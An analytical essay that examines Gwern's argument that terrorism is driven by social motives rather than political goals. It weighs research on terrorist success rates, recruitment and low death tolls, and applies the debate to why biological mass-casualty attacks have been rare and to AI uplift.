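# Gwern's "Terrorism Is Not About Terror" and the argument that terrorists underperform

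## The two essays and the claim that terrorism fails politically

*Terrorism Is Not About Terror* is a 2009 essay by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who writes long, annotated essays on psychology, statistics and technology. Gwern argues that people become terrorists mostly for company and status, and that their groups' political programmes explain rather little of what they do. In a companion essay, *Terrorism Is Not Effective*, also dated 2009, Gwern argues that terrorists kill far fewer people than they easily could, so killing is probably not their main aim.

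Gwern posted *Terrorism is not about Terror* to LessWrong, a forum for debate about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where readers argued about it at length. The companion essay began as one of Gwern's replies in that thread. Gwern has kept revising the first essay, adding answers to those early critics and links to work from as late as 2023. One reader who returned to the forum post found that it had changed and left a link to a 2011 copy.

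Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement, have since applied the argument to a debate about AI and biological weapons, and some of the terms used here come from that debate. *Underperformance* is the gap between the harm terrorists do and the harm they could do with the means they have. The *social explanation* is Gwern's thesis that people take up terrorism mainly for friendship, belonging and status. In a *mass-casualty attack*, the attacker tries to kill many people at once. A *lone actor* plans and carries out an attack without belonging to a group, and an *omnicidal actor* wants to kill all or nearly all of humanity. A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a defined group over a defined period. A *reference class* is the set of past cases that someone chooses to use in predicting a future one. *Uplift* is how much using an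 AI system increases a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools that person already had.

The two essays make one argument between them, though Gwern never numbers its steps. As premises, it runs:

1. Terrorist campaigns rarely win their stated aims.
2. Terrorist groups act in ways that do not serve those aims.
3. They pass over simpler and deadlier methods.
4. Their members join for social reasons.

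Gwern concludes that terrorism is mostly about socializing. He took this kind of argument from the economist Robin Hanson, who has written a series of posts making claims such as "politics is not about policy." Hanson infers what people want from an activity by looking at what it reliably gives them rather than at its official purpose. Premises 1 and 2 are the political half of Gwern's case, and for both he relies heavily on one political scientist, Max Abrahms.

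### The strategic model and its seven puzzles

Gwern argues against the *strategic model* of terrorism, the view that terrorists are rational actors who attack civilians to win stated political goals. The political scientists Kydd and Walter defend a version of this model that treats terrorist violence as costly signaling. A government has no reason to believe a threat that takes no effort or sacrifice to make, but an attack requires enough of both to be credible. They interpret the September 11 attacks as al-Qaida's attempt to make supporting Israel and several Arab regimes more painful for the United States, and to provoke a military response that would rally Muslims.

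In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms (2008) broke the model into three assumptions: terrorists have fairly stable political goals, they weigh at least the most obvious options, and they choose terrorism when they expect it to achieve more politically than the alternatives. Gwern's summary of the model adds stricter conditions, including "unvarying" goals and competent attacks, which makes it easier to refute than the version political scientists defend. Abrahms then listed seven habits of terrorist groups, which he called "puzzles", that each contradict at least one of the assumptions.

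Two of them are evidence against groups having stable goals. Groups change their platforms: France's Action Directe moved between opposing Israel, nuclear energy and the Catholic Church, and the Kurdistan Workers' Party between jihad, Marxist revolution and a secular Kurdish homeland. Groups with the same platform also fight each other. The Tamil Tigers spent part of the 1980s destroying other Tamil separatist organizations, and early in the Algerian War the two rival nationalist movements mostly attacked each other rather than the French. This feuding is weaker evidence than it looks, because a group that expects to rule afterwards has a political reason to get rid of its rivals. The Tigers went on to control much of northern and eastern Sri Lanka, and the National Liberation Front, which won the Algerian feud, went on to govern Algeria.

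Another pair concerns how groups weigh their options. Terrorist groups do not wait until peaceful routes have closed, and they seldom become ordinary political parties later. Terrorism is more common in countries with more freedom of speech and assembly, and in Italy it was present from the start of the protest wave of the late 1960s. Groups also reject compromises that would give them much of what they ask for. The al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades say they want a Palestinian state in the West Bank and Gaza, but according to Abrahms, they responded to Israel's January 2001 offer of Gaza and most of the West Bank with a wave of attacks.

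The remaining three puzzles concern whether terrorism achieves political goals. Groups do not win by attacking civilians, they usually do not claim their attacks, and they carry on after decades of failure or after the grievance has gone. When the Vietnam War ended, members of West Germany's Red Army Faction were upset at losing their cause and took up the Palestinian one. Abrahms used a database from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and found that unknown perpetrators had carried out 64 percent of attacks worldwide since 1968. A government can hardly concede to a demand that nobody has made. Still, it may be obvious to the victims who carried out an attack that a database lists as unclaimed, so the figure probably overstates how often the attackers are unknown.

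### Three objectives out of forty-two

The best-known number for premise 1 comes from an earlier paper, Abrahms (2006). Abrahms listed the 42 stated policy objectives of the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. He graded each objective as a total, partial or limited success, or as no success, and counted both total and partial successes. This was generous to the groups, and so was his decision to credit every success to terrorism, even where a peace process might have caused it, and to deduct nothing for backlash.

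Three objectives (7 percent) counted as successes. Hezbollah drove the multinational peacekeepers out of southern Lebanon in 1984 and the Israelis in 2000, and the Tamil Tigers held part of Sri Lanka from 1990 until they lost the war in 2009. Abrahms compares this with a 34 percent success rate for economic sanctions, which also have a poor reputation.

In Abrahms's list, groups that mostly attacked military and diplomatic targets account for 14 of the 42 objectives and all 3 successes. Groups that mostly attacked civilians account for the other 28 objectives and achieved none of them, which is the source of the "zero percent" in the 2008 paper. The 7 percent figure came first, and both papers cover 28 groups. Gwern mistakes the 42 objectives for 42 groups and presents the 7 percent as a slight retreat from the zero after Abrahms had looked at a larger sample. This error doesn't undermine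 Gwern's conclusion, but it obscures the point Abrahms thought most important, that the choice of target distinguishes successful groups from unsuccessful ones.

His explanation is that people infer a group's aims from the effects of its violence. When a group kills civilians, the public concludes that it wants to destroy their country, whatever aims it states, and sees nothing to bargain over. Some evidence from public opinion supports this. The British became less willing to leave Northern Ireland after the Irish Republican Army (IRA) attacked the public, and Gwern cites studies of Israeli elections in which deaths from terrorism moved voters towards parties that opposed concessions.

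However, every group on the list was still active in 2001, so the sample leaves out any that had won and disbanded earlier, which pushes the success rate down. Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, avoid this problem by covering all 648 groups they could identify between 1968 and 2006. Gwern quotes them as finding that 4 percent of groups obtained their demands. They report that 268 of the groups ended, and that 10 percent of those ended in victory. That is about 27 groups, or 4 percent of the 648, but the 648 include 380 groups that had splintered or were still active, some of which might yet have won. According to RAND (2008), groups with more than 10,000 members won over a quarter of the time, while victory was rare for groups below 1,000, and no religiously motivated group won.

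### Whether concessions count

Gwern's critics on LessWrong objected to judging terrorists by whether they achieve their objectives. "Nobody achieves their objectives," one commenter wrote, guessing that fewer than 7 percent of US presidents would pass the same test. Gwern answered the remark about presidents with a list of the laws and wars that George W. Bush got through. The list does not address the commenter's better point, that Britain would not have compromised with the IRA, or Israel with the Palestinians, without terrorism.

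Gwern compares what the groups wanted with what they got. The IRA fought for a united Ireland, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) wanted a state with East Jerusalem as its capital and a right of return for refugees, and has obtained neither. Hezbollah did expel foreign troops, but by guerrilla war, and it never established the Islamic regime promised in its 1985 manifesto. The comparison is fair, but it leaves open whether a seat in government or a partial withdrawal was worth something to the people who fought for it. Abrahms's 7 percent figure doesn't answer that question, because his 28 groups include neither the PLO nor the IRA that negotiated with London.

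The same two datasets show how much the results depend on the counting rule. The first four rows below use the objectives in Abrahms's dataset, and the last three use the groups in Jones and Libicki's.

| What counts as success | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total or partial success | 42 objectives | 7% |
| Total, partial or limited success | 42 objectives | 17% |
| Total or partial success, groups mainly attacking civilians | 28 objectives | 0% |
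| Total, partial or limited success, groups mainly attacking civilians | 28 objectives | 11% |
| Victory | all 648 groups | 4% |
| Victory | 268 groups that ended | 10% |
| Victory or political accommodation | 268 groups that ended | 53% |

The zero figure depends on leaving out limited successes. Abrahms credits al-Qaida with one, for its aim of expelling the United States from the Persian Gulf, and Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad with one each, for progress towards a Palestinian state. The 53 percent figure overstates success, because a political accommodation can mean that a group dropped most of its demands in exchange for legal status. Most of the groups that ended this way also had narrow goals to begin with.

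Robert Pape, the political scientist whom defenders of terrorism's effectiveness cite most, examined eleven suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 and linked six to significant policy changes by the target state. He got this high figure by counting concessions liberally. Abrahms replies that ten of the eleven campaigns were against Israel, Sri Lanka or Turkey, and that some of the victories were minor. For example, Pape counts Israel's limited withdrawals of 1994 as two wins, though the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent over the period. Gwern adds that suicide campaigns may not be typical of terrorism. Still, Pape's cases do show governments giving something up under attack, which contradicts a strict reading of premise 1.

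### Rebels with and without terrorism

A low success rate means little on its own, since most weak rebels lose whatever they do. To judge terrorism's effect, we need to compare groups that use it with similar groups that left civilians alone. The political scientist Page Fortna did this for 104 rebel groups in civil wars between 1989 and 2009, 24 of which used high-casualty terrorism. None of the 24 defeated its government outright, compared with about 20 percent of the others (Slate 2015). If each of the 24 had also had a 20 percent chance, all of them would have failed about once in 200 times.

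Fortna also counted outcomes short of victory, ranking them from defeat through fizzling out, stalemate and negotiated settlement to outright victory. She still concluded that the drawbacks of terrorism generally outweigh its advantages. In a passage quoted in Defense One's *How Terrorism Prolongs Conflict But Loses the War* (2015), she calls terrorism a cheap way to inflict pain and says the groups that use it are hard to eliminate, but finds it "useless for taking or holding territory." Weakness could explain part of the raw gap, if groups already too weak to hold territory are the ones that turn to terrorism.

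The main contrary result is from Thomas (2014), *Rewarding Bad Behavior*, which used monthly data on African civil conflicts from 1989 to 2010 and found that groups which carried out more terror attacks were more likely to enter negotiations and gained more concessions. Thomas attributes this to the "power to hurt", meaning that attacks undermine a state's ability to win, so the state tries conciliation. This conflicts less with Fortna's finding than it seems to, because Thomas counted talks and concessions during wars while Fortna looked at how wars ended, and a group can gain several concessions along the way and still finish badly. But Thomas and Fortna still disagree about whether a rebel leader would be foolish to try terrorism.

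*The effectiveness of terrorism*, a review of the field, cites evidence that groups with grand aims do worse than groups with modest ones, and that governments concede less to groups that attack civilians, even after controlling for the strength of both sides and the size of the demand. Premise 1 therefore holds best for the groups Gwern has most in mind, those that kill civilians in pursuit of sweeping change, and is much less secure for a separatist army that also uses terrorism.

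### From failure to motive

Gwern's argument depends on the failures being evidence of what terrorists want. It helps to distinguish a group's *outcome goals*, the political results it says it wants, from its *process goals*, the benefits the violence brings to the group itself, such as attention, recruits and cohesion. Terrorism serves process goals rather well. For instance, after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven members of Israel's Olympic team at Munich in 1972, the United Nations invited the PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, to address the General Assembly. Abrahms deliberately left process goals out of his 2006 count.

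Abrahms thinks people are really drawn to terrorist groups by the benefits of membership. In *How Terrorism Ends* (Middle East Quarterly, 2010), he argues that a political concession is a collective benefit, which sympathizers who stay at home would share, whereas only members get the pleasure of belonging to an exciting, close-knit group. But attention, recruits and outside support also serve political ends, since a movement needs them before it can win anything. Polo and González, in *The Power to Resist*, therefore treat terrorism in civil wars as a way to mobilize support, though one that can backfire by alienating civilians.

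*What Makes Terrorists Tick*, a published reply to Abrahms, goes further and argues that a strategic view can explain all seven puzzles if one considers a group's internal dynamics. Later work by Abrahms himself gives this some support. He and a co-author found that operatives further from the leadership have more freedom and are more inclined to attack civilians. The leaders of such a group may sincerely want a political settlement while their subordinates wreck it.

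Abrahms's two papers are also in tension. In 2006 he measured failure against groups' stated objectives because he considered these a generally stable and reliable guide to what groups intend. Two years later he argued that groups' platforms change over time and that many members hardly know them. If the later paper is right, the 7 percent success rate measures how often groups achieved goals that few of their members were pursuing.

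Terrorists may also be mistaken about what works. Abrahms rejected this explanation in 2008, arguing that fighters learn the true balance of strength within a few years, while terrorist groups last for decades. He took it more seriously in a 2012 article that Gwern quotes in the notes. There he observed that Osama bin Laden modelled the September 11 attacks on the American and French withdrawals from Lebanon, the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the American withdrawal from Somalia. All of those withdrawals followed attacks on soldiers. A leader who drew the wrong lesson from them could fail completely even if he sincerely wanted to achieve his stated goals.

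## Why terrorists pass over deadlier methods

In the companion essay, Gwern considers how many people terrorists kill, which is easier to count than political success. He argues that they kill fewer than they could because people who joined for companionship prefer attacks that are exciting to plan with friends, even when duller ones would kill more.

### How much terrorists underperform

Gwern drew on a database of more than 19,000 terrorist incidents between 1968 and 2004, in which only about 35 percent of attacks injured anyone. A lack of money doesn't seem to hold attackers back. Three quarters of the European attacks in the figures he cites cost less than $10,000, and Osama bin Laden put the cost of September 11 at $500,000. Gwern also compares terrorists with mass murderers who acted alone and hardly prepared. In 1982, after a drunken argument with his girlfriend, the South Korean policeman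 Woo Bum-kon killed at least 56 people, a toll few organized plots reach after months of work.

Both comparisons exaggerate the gap. A bomber who destroys an empty office at night may have wanted it empty, and we can't tell from a casualty count whether the attack failed. Gwern took his mass murderers from a list that ranks killers by number of victims, so he is comparing the deadliest lone killers with typical terrorists. A fairer comparison would use the deadliest terrorists, and the 19 hijackers of September 11 killed about 157 people each. Since 2009, the record for a lone killer has also passed to Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and then to the man who killed at least 84 in Nice in 2016. Both were terrorists by most definitions, so the record no longer shows that terrorists kill fewer people than other murderers do.

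Willing and capable people seem to be scarcer than money. According to testimony Gwern quotes in a note, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organized the September 11 attacks, sent 19 hijackers because he could not find more. Al-Qaida gave up a simultaneous attack on the West Coast for the same reason. This shortage helps explain why no attack on the same scale followed September 11, but not why al-Qaida's many sympathizers so rarely tried anything simpler.

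### When restraint is good strategy

Low death tolls are less puzzling if the first essay is right that killing civilians backfires. Gwern's notes to that essay cite a study of international hostage crises between 1978 and 2005, in which hostage-takers who killed or hurt their captives were less likely to get what they demanded. In H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum on international security, Abrahms described the research as "rather united" in finding that terrorism strengthens hardliners and so makes a deal less likely.

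A group that understood this would try to limit civilian deaths, and several leaders did understand it. Che Guevara and the Vietnamese general Vo Nguyen Giap warned their fighters against attacking the population. Even bin Laden, in the months before his death, told his lieutenants to stop targeting Western civilians.

Gwern's evidence of political failure therefore counts against the view that terrorists are good at calculating political effects, while his evidence of low death tolls counts against a different view, that they want to kill as many people as possible. That second view isn't part of the strategic model. In *The Strategy of Terrorism*, Smith and Neumann (2007) treat terrorism as a strategy that exploits the psychological impact of attacks that are usually small, so low death tolls are normal on their account. They also think many campaigns fail. Gwern concludes only that terrorists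 are either stupid or care about something more than killing, and a defender of the strategic model can accept the second option.

Gwern could reply that few groups show consistent restraint. Killing even a handful of civilians provokes the backlash, so a careful strategist would attack soldiers or nobody. This is a good reply, but part of the answer may be that leaders don't fully control their members. Political Violence at a Glance's *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (2015) gives two reasons why junior members are more willing than leaders to harm civilians. Atrocities can win them promotion, and they have fewer resources, so they choose softer targets. Abrahms and his co-author also found that groups became more likely to attack civilians after drone strikes had weakened their leadership, as we would expect if leaders had been restraining their members. These findings are awkward for the social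 explanation too, because here members who seek status within the group kill more civilians.

### Why people join

Gwern's evidence on motives comes largely from Abrahms, who applied the *natural systems model* from organization theory to terrorist groups. According to this model, people join organizations mainly for solidarity with other members, and an organization whose members value solidarity most will put its own survival ahead of its official purpose. Schneier on Security's *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists* compares such recruits to young people who join street gangs.

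According to the most quoted figure, about 1,100 Turkish militants were ten times more likely to say they had joined because their friends were members than because of the group's ideology. Abrahms took it from a 2007 presentation to the Council of Europe, and neither he nor Gwern gives the wording of the question. The results from another Turkish sample are more mixed. Teymur, Sahliyeh and colleagues (2007), in *Recruitment Process of Terrorist Organizations*, used captured documents in which candidates for senior membership in the DHKP/C, a Marxist group, answered a questionnaire. Friends drew in 32 percent of them and relatives introduced another 24 percent, while 15 percent came through the group's publications. But 41 percent already had ties to a leftist party, so many seem to have followed people they knew into a cause they already supported. They also had a reason to appear committed,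 since they were answering their own leaders.

Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist who studies terrorist networks, used public sources to examine roughly 172 jihadists. Nearly two thirds had joined together with a group of friends or had a longtime friend who was already a member. This is good evidence of how people join, but weaker evidence of why. A secret organization cannot advertise, and a friend who vouches for a recruit helps keep informers out, so it would recruit through friends even if every member cared only about the cause. A study of 516 Guantanamo detainees by researchers at West Point, the US military academy, comes closer to testing motives. It found that knowing an al-Qaida member predicted involvement in terrorism better than belief in jihad did, with other factors held constant. However, the sample contained only detainees, so the study cannot show how they differed from believers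 who stayed at home.

Abrahms also argues that terrorist groups attract lonely and alienated people, but Gwern quotes contrary research by the psychologist Ariel Merari. Merari's team interviewed the families of 32 of 34 Palestinian suicide bombers and found that the bombers were not especially friendless, fatherless or jobless. If Merari is right, people may still join for friendship, but not because they lack friends.

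Some later work puts more weight on belief. Dawson (2022), in *Talking to Foreign Fighters*, reports interviews with 20 people who had gone to fight in Syria and Iraq. They interpreted almost every part of their lives in religious terms, and Dawson finds it implausible that religious commitment was not a primary motive. He also warns that what such people say about themselves may be unreliable. The same caution applies to militants who say they joined because of their friends.

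Financial records avoid the problem of self-reporting. In 2010 RAND researchers studied the accounts of al-Qaida in Iraq and found that it spent most of its money on members, including payments to the families of dead and imprisoned fighters. Even counting those payments, members gave up at least half of their expected lifetime income. Greed is therefore a poor explanation for their membership, but either religious devotion or loyalty to friends could explain the sacrifice. Each additional attack was associated with about $2,700 in transfers from the group's provincial administration, which suggests that an attack cost more than its materials. Gwern suspects waste and skimming, though some of the money may have gone toward keeping the organization together.

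Gwern's evidence includes a story that a senior general of Fatah, the main faction of the PLO, told the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman, who published it in *The Atlantic*. In 1973 Fatah decided that Black September, the unit behind the Munich attack, had outlived its usefulness. It brought roughly a hundred young women to Beirut to meet the unit's men. Each man who married would get $3,000, an apartment and a nonviolent job, plus another $5,000 if the couple had a baby within a year. The general said that all the men married, and that afterwards none would agree to travel abroad, for fear of arrest.

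The story comes only from a man who helped to run the scheme. Even if his account is accurate, the men received money, homes and jobs along with wives, and any of these might have given them something to lose. The story is better evidence that family life can lead people to give up violence than that the lack of it made them violent. It also shows Fatah's leaders closing down a unit that no longer served them, as the strategic model would predict.

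This points to the main weakness of premise 4, which is that people's reasons for joining need not explain what their leaders attack. An army's recruits may enlist with their school friends while its generals still have war aims. Abrahms anticipated this comparison and argued that armies build comradeship to win, whereas terrorist groups regularly sacrifice their goals to preserve the group. He added that leaders themselves are often vague about what they want. The founder of the Red Army Faction, when asked what society the group hoped to create, replied, "That is not our concern." But a group that is vague about the future it wants can still have a definite immediate aim, such as making a foreign army leave.

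The point about internal dynamics in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* applies to the choice of attack. If leaders depend on followers and supporters, they may have to choose actions that please them, even ones that look self-defeating to outsiders. Social motives would then influence the choice without replacing political aims.

### Other explanations for low death tolls

There are at least six alternatives to the social explanation, and each predicts something different.

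| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Social motives | Groups prefer exciting joint projects and stay together after their cause has gone |
| Publicity | Attacks are dramatic and symbolic, and groups make sure people know who did them |
| Incompetence | Terrorists often attempt mass killing and usually botch it |
| Distrust of subordinates | Leaders supervise closely, demand paperwork and permit few independent attacks |
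| Lack of ideas | A simple method stays rare until someone uses it publicly, then spreads quickly |
| Policing | Large plots fail more often than small ones, and attackers turn to simpler methods as security tightens |
| Deliberate restraint | Death tolls depend on leaders' orders and rise when leaders lose control |

A LessWrong commenter, citing *Terror and Consent* by the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt, suggested that terrorists choose spectacular attacks because they want publicity, even if other attacks would kill more people. The terrorism researcher Schmid makes the related point that such violence often causes fear out of proportion to the harm done.

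Gwern answers that most attacks go unclaimed, which would be odd if they were propaganda, though the public can often guess who was responsible. He also recalls that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, frightened Americans even more than September 11 had. That memory counts against the idea that terrorists need spectacle, but supports the broader idea that they can frighten a country without killing many people.

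Gwern accepts many of the common stories about incompetent terrorists, but he doubts that stupidity can explain the behavior of so many groups over so long a period. It could if capable people usually have better things to do, because every group would then face the same shortage of talent. But incompetence explains why plots fail better than it explains why groups attempt a difficult plot when an easier one is available.

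There is concrete evidence of distrust within terrorist groups. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a leader of al-Qaida, criticized operatives in Yemen for buying a new fax machine when a cheaper used one would have done, and members of Italy's Red Brigades spent more time on paperwork than on training or attacks. Gwern takes al-Qaida's insistence on receipts as a sign that its members were less devoted to the cause than people think. That may be true of the members, but a leader who checks receipts could be trying to save money for the cause. Distrust therefore explains some of the inefficiency, but it doesn't show that the leaders' aims are insincere.

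Policing can explain why many elaborate plots fail, since they take longer and involve more people who might talk. But it does not explain why groups choose such plots, because good policing should, if anything, push them towards simple attacks.

### How vehicle attacks spread

In a 2019 EA Forum post about dangerous information, Davis Kingsley pointed out that factories had been mass-producing trucks for about a century before vehicle attacks became common, so new technology could not explain their sudden rise. Kingsley argued that attackers hadn't thought of the method before, because they are "cunning but unimaginative", able to carry out a known plan but unlikely to invent one. The post also cited a fatal case of product tampering in Chicago in 1982, which many copycats followed.

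Some readers of the post were not convinced. One remembered commentators discussing simple attacks of this kind between 2001 and 2005, with no noticeable effect. Kingsley acknowledged that attackers had used vehicles against Israelis before the method reached Europe. So the idea was available, at least to anyone who followed the news closely. Another reader thought that terrorists who overlook such obvious methods are probably not trying very hard, and took this as support for Gwern's theory.

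Miller and Hayward (2018), in *Rise in vehicle ramming attacks a 'social virus' spread through media networks*, describe two waves of ramming attacks, one in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in 2015 and another in Western Europe, North America and Australia. Most propaganda recommending ramming appeared only after prominent attacks, so it probably did not start the trend. They also doubt that tighter security pushed attackers towards simpler methods, because that security had been in place for decades before the attacks increased.

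Miller and Hayward argue instead that people copied attacks they had seen in the media, even when they hated the previous attacker's cause. In June 2017, a man provoked by an ISIS-inspired attack on London Bridge drove at Muslims near a mosque in Finsbury Park, London, 16 days later. Two more vehicle attacks on Muslims followed within six days, one in London and one in France. Miller and Hayward compare this pattern with the wave of aircraft hijackings in the 1960s and 1970s.

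This evidence favors a modified version of Kingsley's explanation, in which attackers lacked a vivid example of someone carrying out the idea more than they lacked the idea itself. But the timing alone cannot prove imitation, because ISIS was also recruiting many more potential attackers in those years. One of Kingsley's readers added that ISIS may have valued indiscriminate killing more than al-Qaida did, which would mean that doctrine also affects the choice of method. Whatever the cause, a method that terrorists have ignored for decades can become common within a few years.

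### Safer company and lone attackers

One commenter on Gwern's LessWrong post asked why terrorists who want company don't "just go down the pub", which is much less likely to get them killed or imprisoned. One answer is that the danger is part of the attraction. Political psychologists whom Abrahms cites think that shared risk makes terrorist groups closer than other voluntary associations. Another commenter suggested that people specifically want to belong to a high-status group with money and a purpose. These are reasonable answers, but a terrorist group has high status only among people who admire what it does, and they usually admire it for reasons that are at least partly political.

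The same critic pointed out that people everywhere like to socialize, yet some societies have far more terrorism than others. The social explanation alone cannot account for this difference. Metinsoy (2016), in *Joining a terrorist organisation and committing violence*, identifies disconnection from society and a search for solidarity as important early steps towards radicalization, but both are common in places with hardly any terrorism.

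A more promising answer in the thread compared terrorists with celibate monks. Becoming a monk makes sense only in a society whose history has created monasteries, and terrorism likewise offers friends and status only where terrorist groups already exist. To explain why one country has such groups and another doesn't, we have to look at each country's conflicts, government and history. The social explanation therefore accounts better for which of many angry people will join a group than for where groups will form.

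Lone actors are the hardest case for Gwern, since they have no group to join. He replies that most supposed lone wolves had companions. This is true of Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 with help from friends. It is less convincing for Eric Rudolph, an American bomber whose community celebrated him during his years as a fugitive, because admiration after his attacks is poor evidence that he had companions before them. Gwern treats isolated attackers, such as Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", as extremely rare exceptions that mental illness can explain. That makes his theory hard to refute, because he can count any attacker with friends as support for it and attribute the remaining cases to illness.

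Gwern also extends the theory to online friendships. Jihadist forums used to reward active members with points and ranks, much as computer games do, and he predicts that most of these members will be harmless because distant friends find it harder to shame anyone into acting. But if exchanging messages with strangers counts as belonging, very few people are alone, and the theory is no longer much help in predicting who will attack.

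Gwern uses lone attackers as his standard for how many people a determined killer can kill. If groups underperform because their members are enjoying each other's company, that gives no reason to expect lone attackers to underperform, since they have no group to distract them. In an appendix to the companion essay, Gwern suggests that people outside terrorist groups do so little damage because hardly anyone wants destruction enough to give up comfort, safety and everything else for it.

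## Why biological mass-casualty attacks have been rare

Disease has killed far more people than bombs have, yet terrorists have hardly ever used it. Most terrorists may never have had the means to start an epidemic, whereas Gwern's examples were methods that almost anyone could use. The rarity of biological attacks may therefore not be the extreme case of underperformance that it appears to be.

### The record

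*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a RAND report by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), uses figures from the Global Terrorism Database, kept at the University of Maryland. The database lists 209,706 attacks over about 50 years, 36 of which involved a biological weapon. Those 36 attacks killed a median of zero people and an average of 0.25, which implies about nine deaths in all.

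The RAND report puts the biological share of attacks at 0.0001 percent, and a summary on the EA Forum repeated the figure. The correct figure is about 0.017 percent, or one attack in 5,800. The researchers seem to have put a percent sign after the raw fraction, which makes biological attacks look about 170 times rarer than they were.

Other counts differ because they include different kinds of events. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites an analysis that found 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used a broader database that also covers threats and plans, and found 123 biological events with 19 deaths between 1990 and 2020. The same database has 434 chemical events with 965 deaths,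 so the average chemical event killed about 14 times as many people. Two fifths of the biological events involved a single plant toxin, which can't pass from one person to another. The record therefore provides evidence mostly about small poisonings and threats, and very little about epidemics.

The rarity of serious attacks has three main explanations. Few people may want to kill large numbers with disease, those who want to may be unable to, or biological weapons may suit most attackers' aims so badly that even a capable and ruthless group would choose something else. If lack of ability is the main obstacle, attacks should become more common as biology gets easier, but easier biology would not remove a shortage of motive.

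Gwern's social explanation belongs with the first of these, but it fits imperfectly because a secret laboratory is the kind of elaborate joint project he thinks terrorists enjoy.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to cause mass death and had unusual resources for doing so. In the West Point journal CTC Sentinel (September 2026), the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen describes a group with tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and recruits from among Japan's best scientists. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons program the most extensive known outside a government. Its biological attacks repeatedly failed, but Bleek concludes that this did not deter the cult.

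Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a study of why Aum failed (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, *Aum Shinrikyo*, 2011). His team interviewed key members of the cult, some of them on death row. At the study's launch, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum did make a nerve agent, and used it to kill 13 people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Even this was a small toll for a group with so much money attacking a crowded, enclosed place.

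Aum is strong evidence that terrorists have lacked the ability to carry out such attacks. The cult plainly had the motive, and if it had chosen its weapons by weighing the pros and cons, it would probably have given up on biology sooner. It also fits poorly with the social explanation, because it offered its followers an intense communal life and its leaders still tried to kill on a large scale. But Aum is only one group, and its failures in the 1990s don't tell us how a better-run program would do today. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that analysts rely on the case partly because they have so few others.

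Bergen adds other groups that wanted more advanced weapons than they could build. Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist before September 11 and claimed afterwards to have chemical and nuclear weapons. The Islamic State had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but its chemical weapons stayed crude. Bergen concludes that the barriers to entry were too high. His examples are mostly chemical or nuclear, so they bear on biology only indirectly, but they do show that money, territory and educated recruits were not enough to overcome those barriers.

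### The anthrax letters

In October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and members of Congress, and five people died. The letters included the words "Death to America", so they seemed to be a follow-up to September 11. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, who researched biological weapons for the US government, had acted alone. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, so no court has tested that conclusion.

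If the FBI was right, the case supports the second explanation, because the attacker had expertise and laboratory access that almost no terrorist has. But a lack of ability cannot explain why he killed so few people. Bergen compares Ivins with Omar Mateen, who shot and killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016 without training from any terrorist group. Perhaps the weapon was less deadly than its reputation, or the sender did not want a massacre. The latter seems likelier to me here than in Aum's case, because he addressed his letters to chosen recipients.

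The long training that biology demands may itself be why few people have both the motive and the ability to carry out a biological attack. People who spend a decade becoming virologists usually have careers and families to lose, while most people who want to commit a massacre have no such training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* calls this gap between skill and motivation "tenuous".

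### Poor weapons for most purposes

Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, she reports that biological weapons are hard to make and are also "bad weapons". An attacker can't control when or where a virus spreads, and vaccinating one's own side first would give the plan away. Olvera argues that for almost any real aim, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable.

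This explains why a separatist movement would avoid a contagious disease that could kill its own supporters. It works less well for agents that do not spread between people, because attackers can direct them at particular targets, as with the anthrax letters sent to specific offices. Olvera also mentions a group that used a biological agent to influence a local election and caused no deaths. Making people ill may have seemed more useful for that purpose than killing them.

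Olvera's explanation also conflicts with Gwern's. She assumes that people who want to do harm pick the tool most likely to achieve their goal, while Gwern argues that terrorists don't. Both expect few biological attacks, but if Gwern is right, the poor fit between biological weapons and terrorists' goals offers less protection than Olvera thinks. A group that ignores its own interests when it chooses targets might also ignore them when it chooses weapons, as Aum seems to have done.

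Olvera accepts that the calculation could change, for example if automated laboratories reduced the skill required or if economic upheaval produced new kinds of attackers. She also thinks advocacy organizations have incentives to dwell on the worst case. Such fears have been exaggerated before. After September 11, Vice President Dick Cheney traveled with a full biohazard suit, and the Bush administration went to war partly over weapons that Iraq did not have. Bergen tells this history as a warning against hype, but he takes the current alarm about AI and synthetic biology more seriously because it comes from industry leaders instead of politicians. That is a weak reason, because people who build AI systems may know what the systems can do but have no special knowledge of what terrorists want.

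### How many people are able and willing?

*How big are risks from non-state actors?* (Rose Hadshar, 2022) divides the problem into how many people could cause a catastrophe and how many would be willing to. For the second question, Hadshar used the Global Terrorism Database to calculate that from 2010 to 2019 there were about 1.45 terrorist attacks of all kinds per million people a year worldwide, and 0.3 per million in the West. Very few of these attacks were biological.

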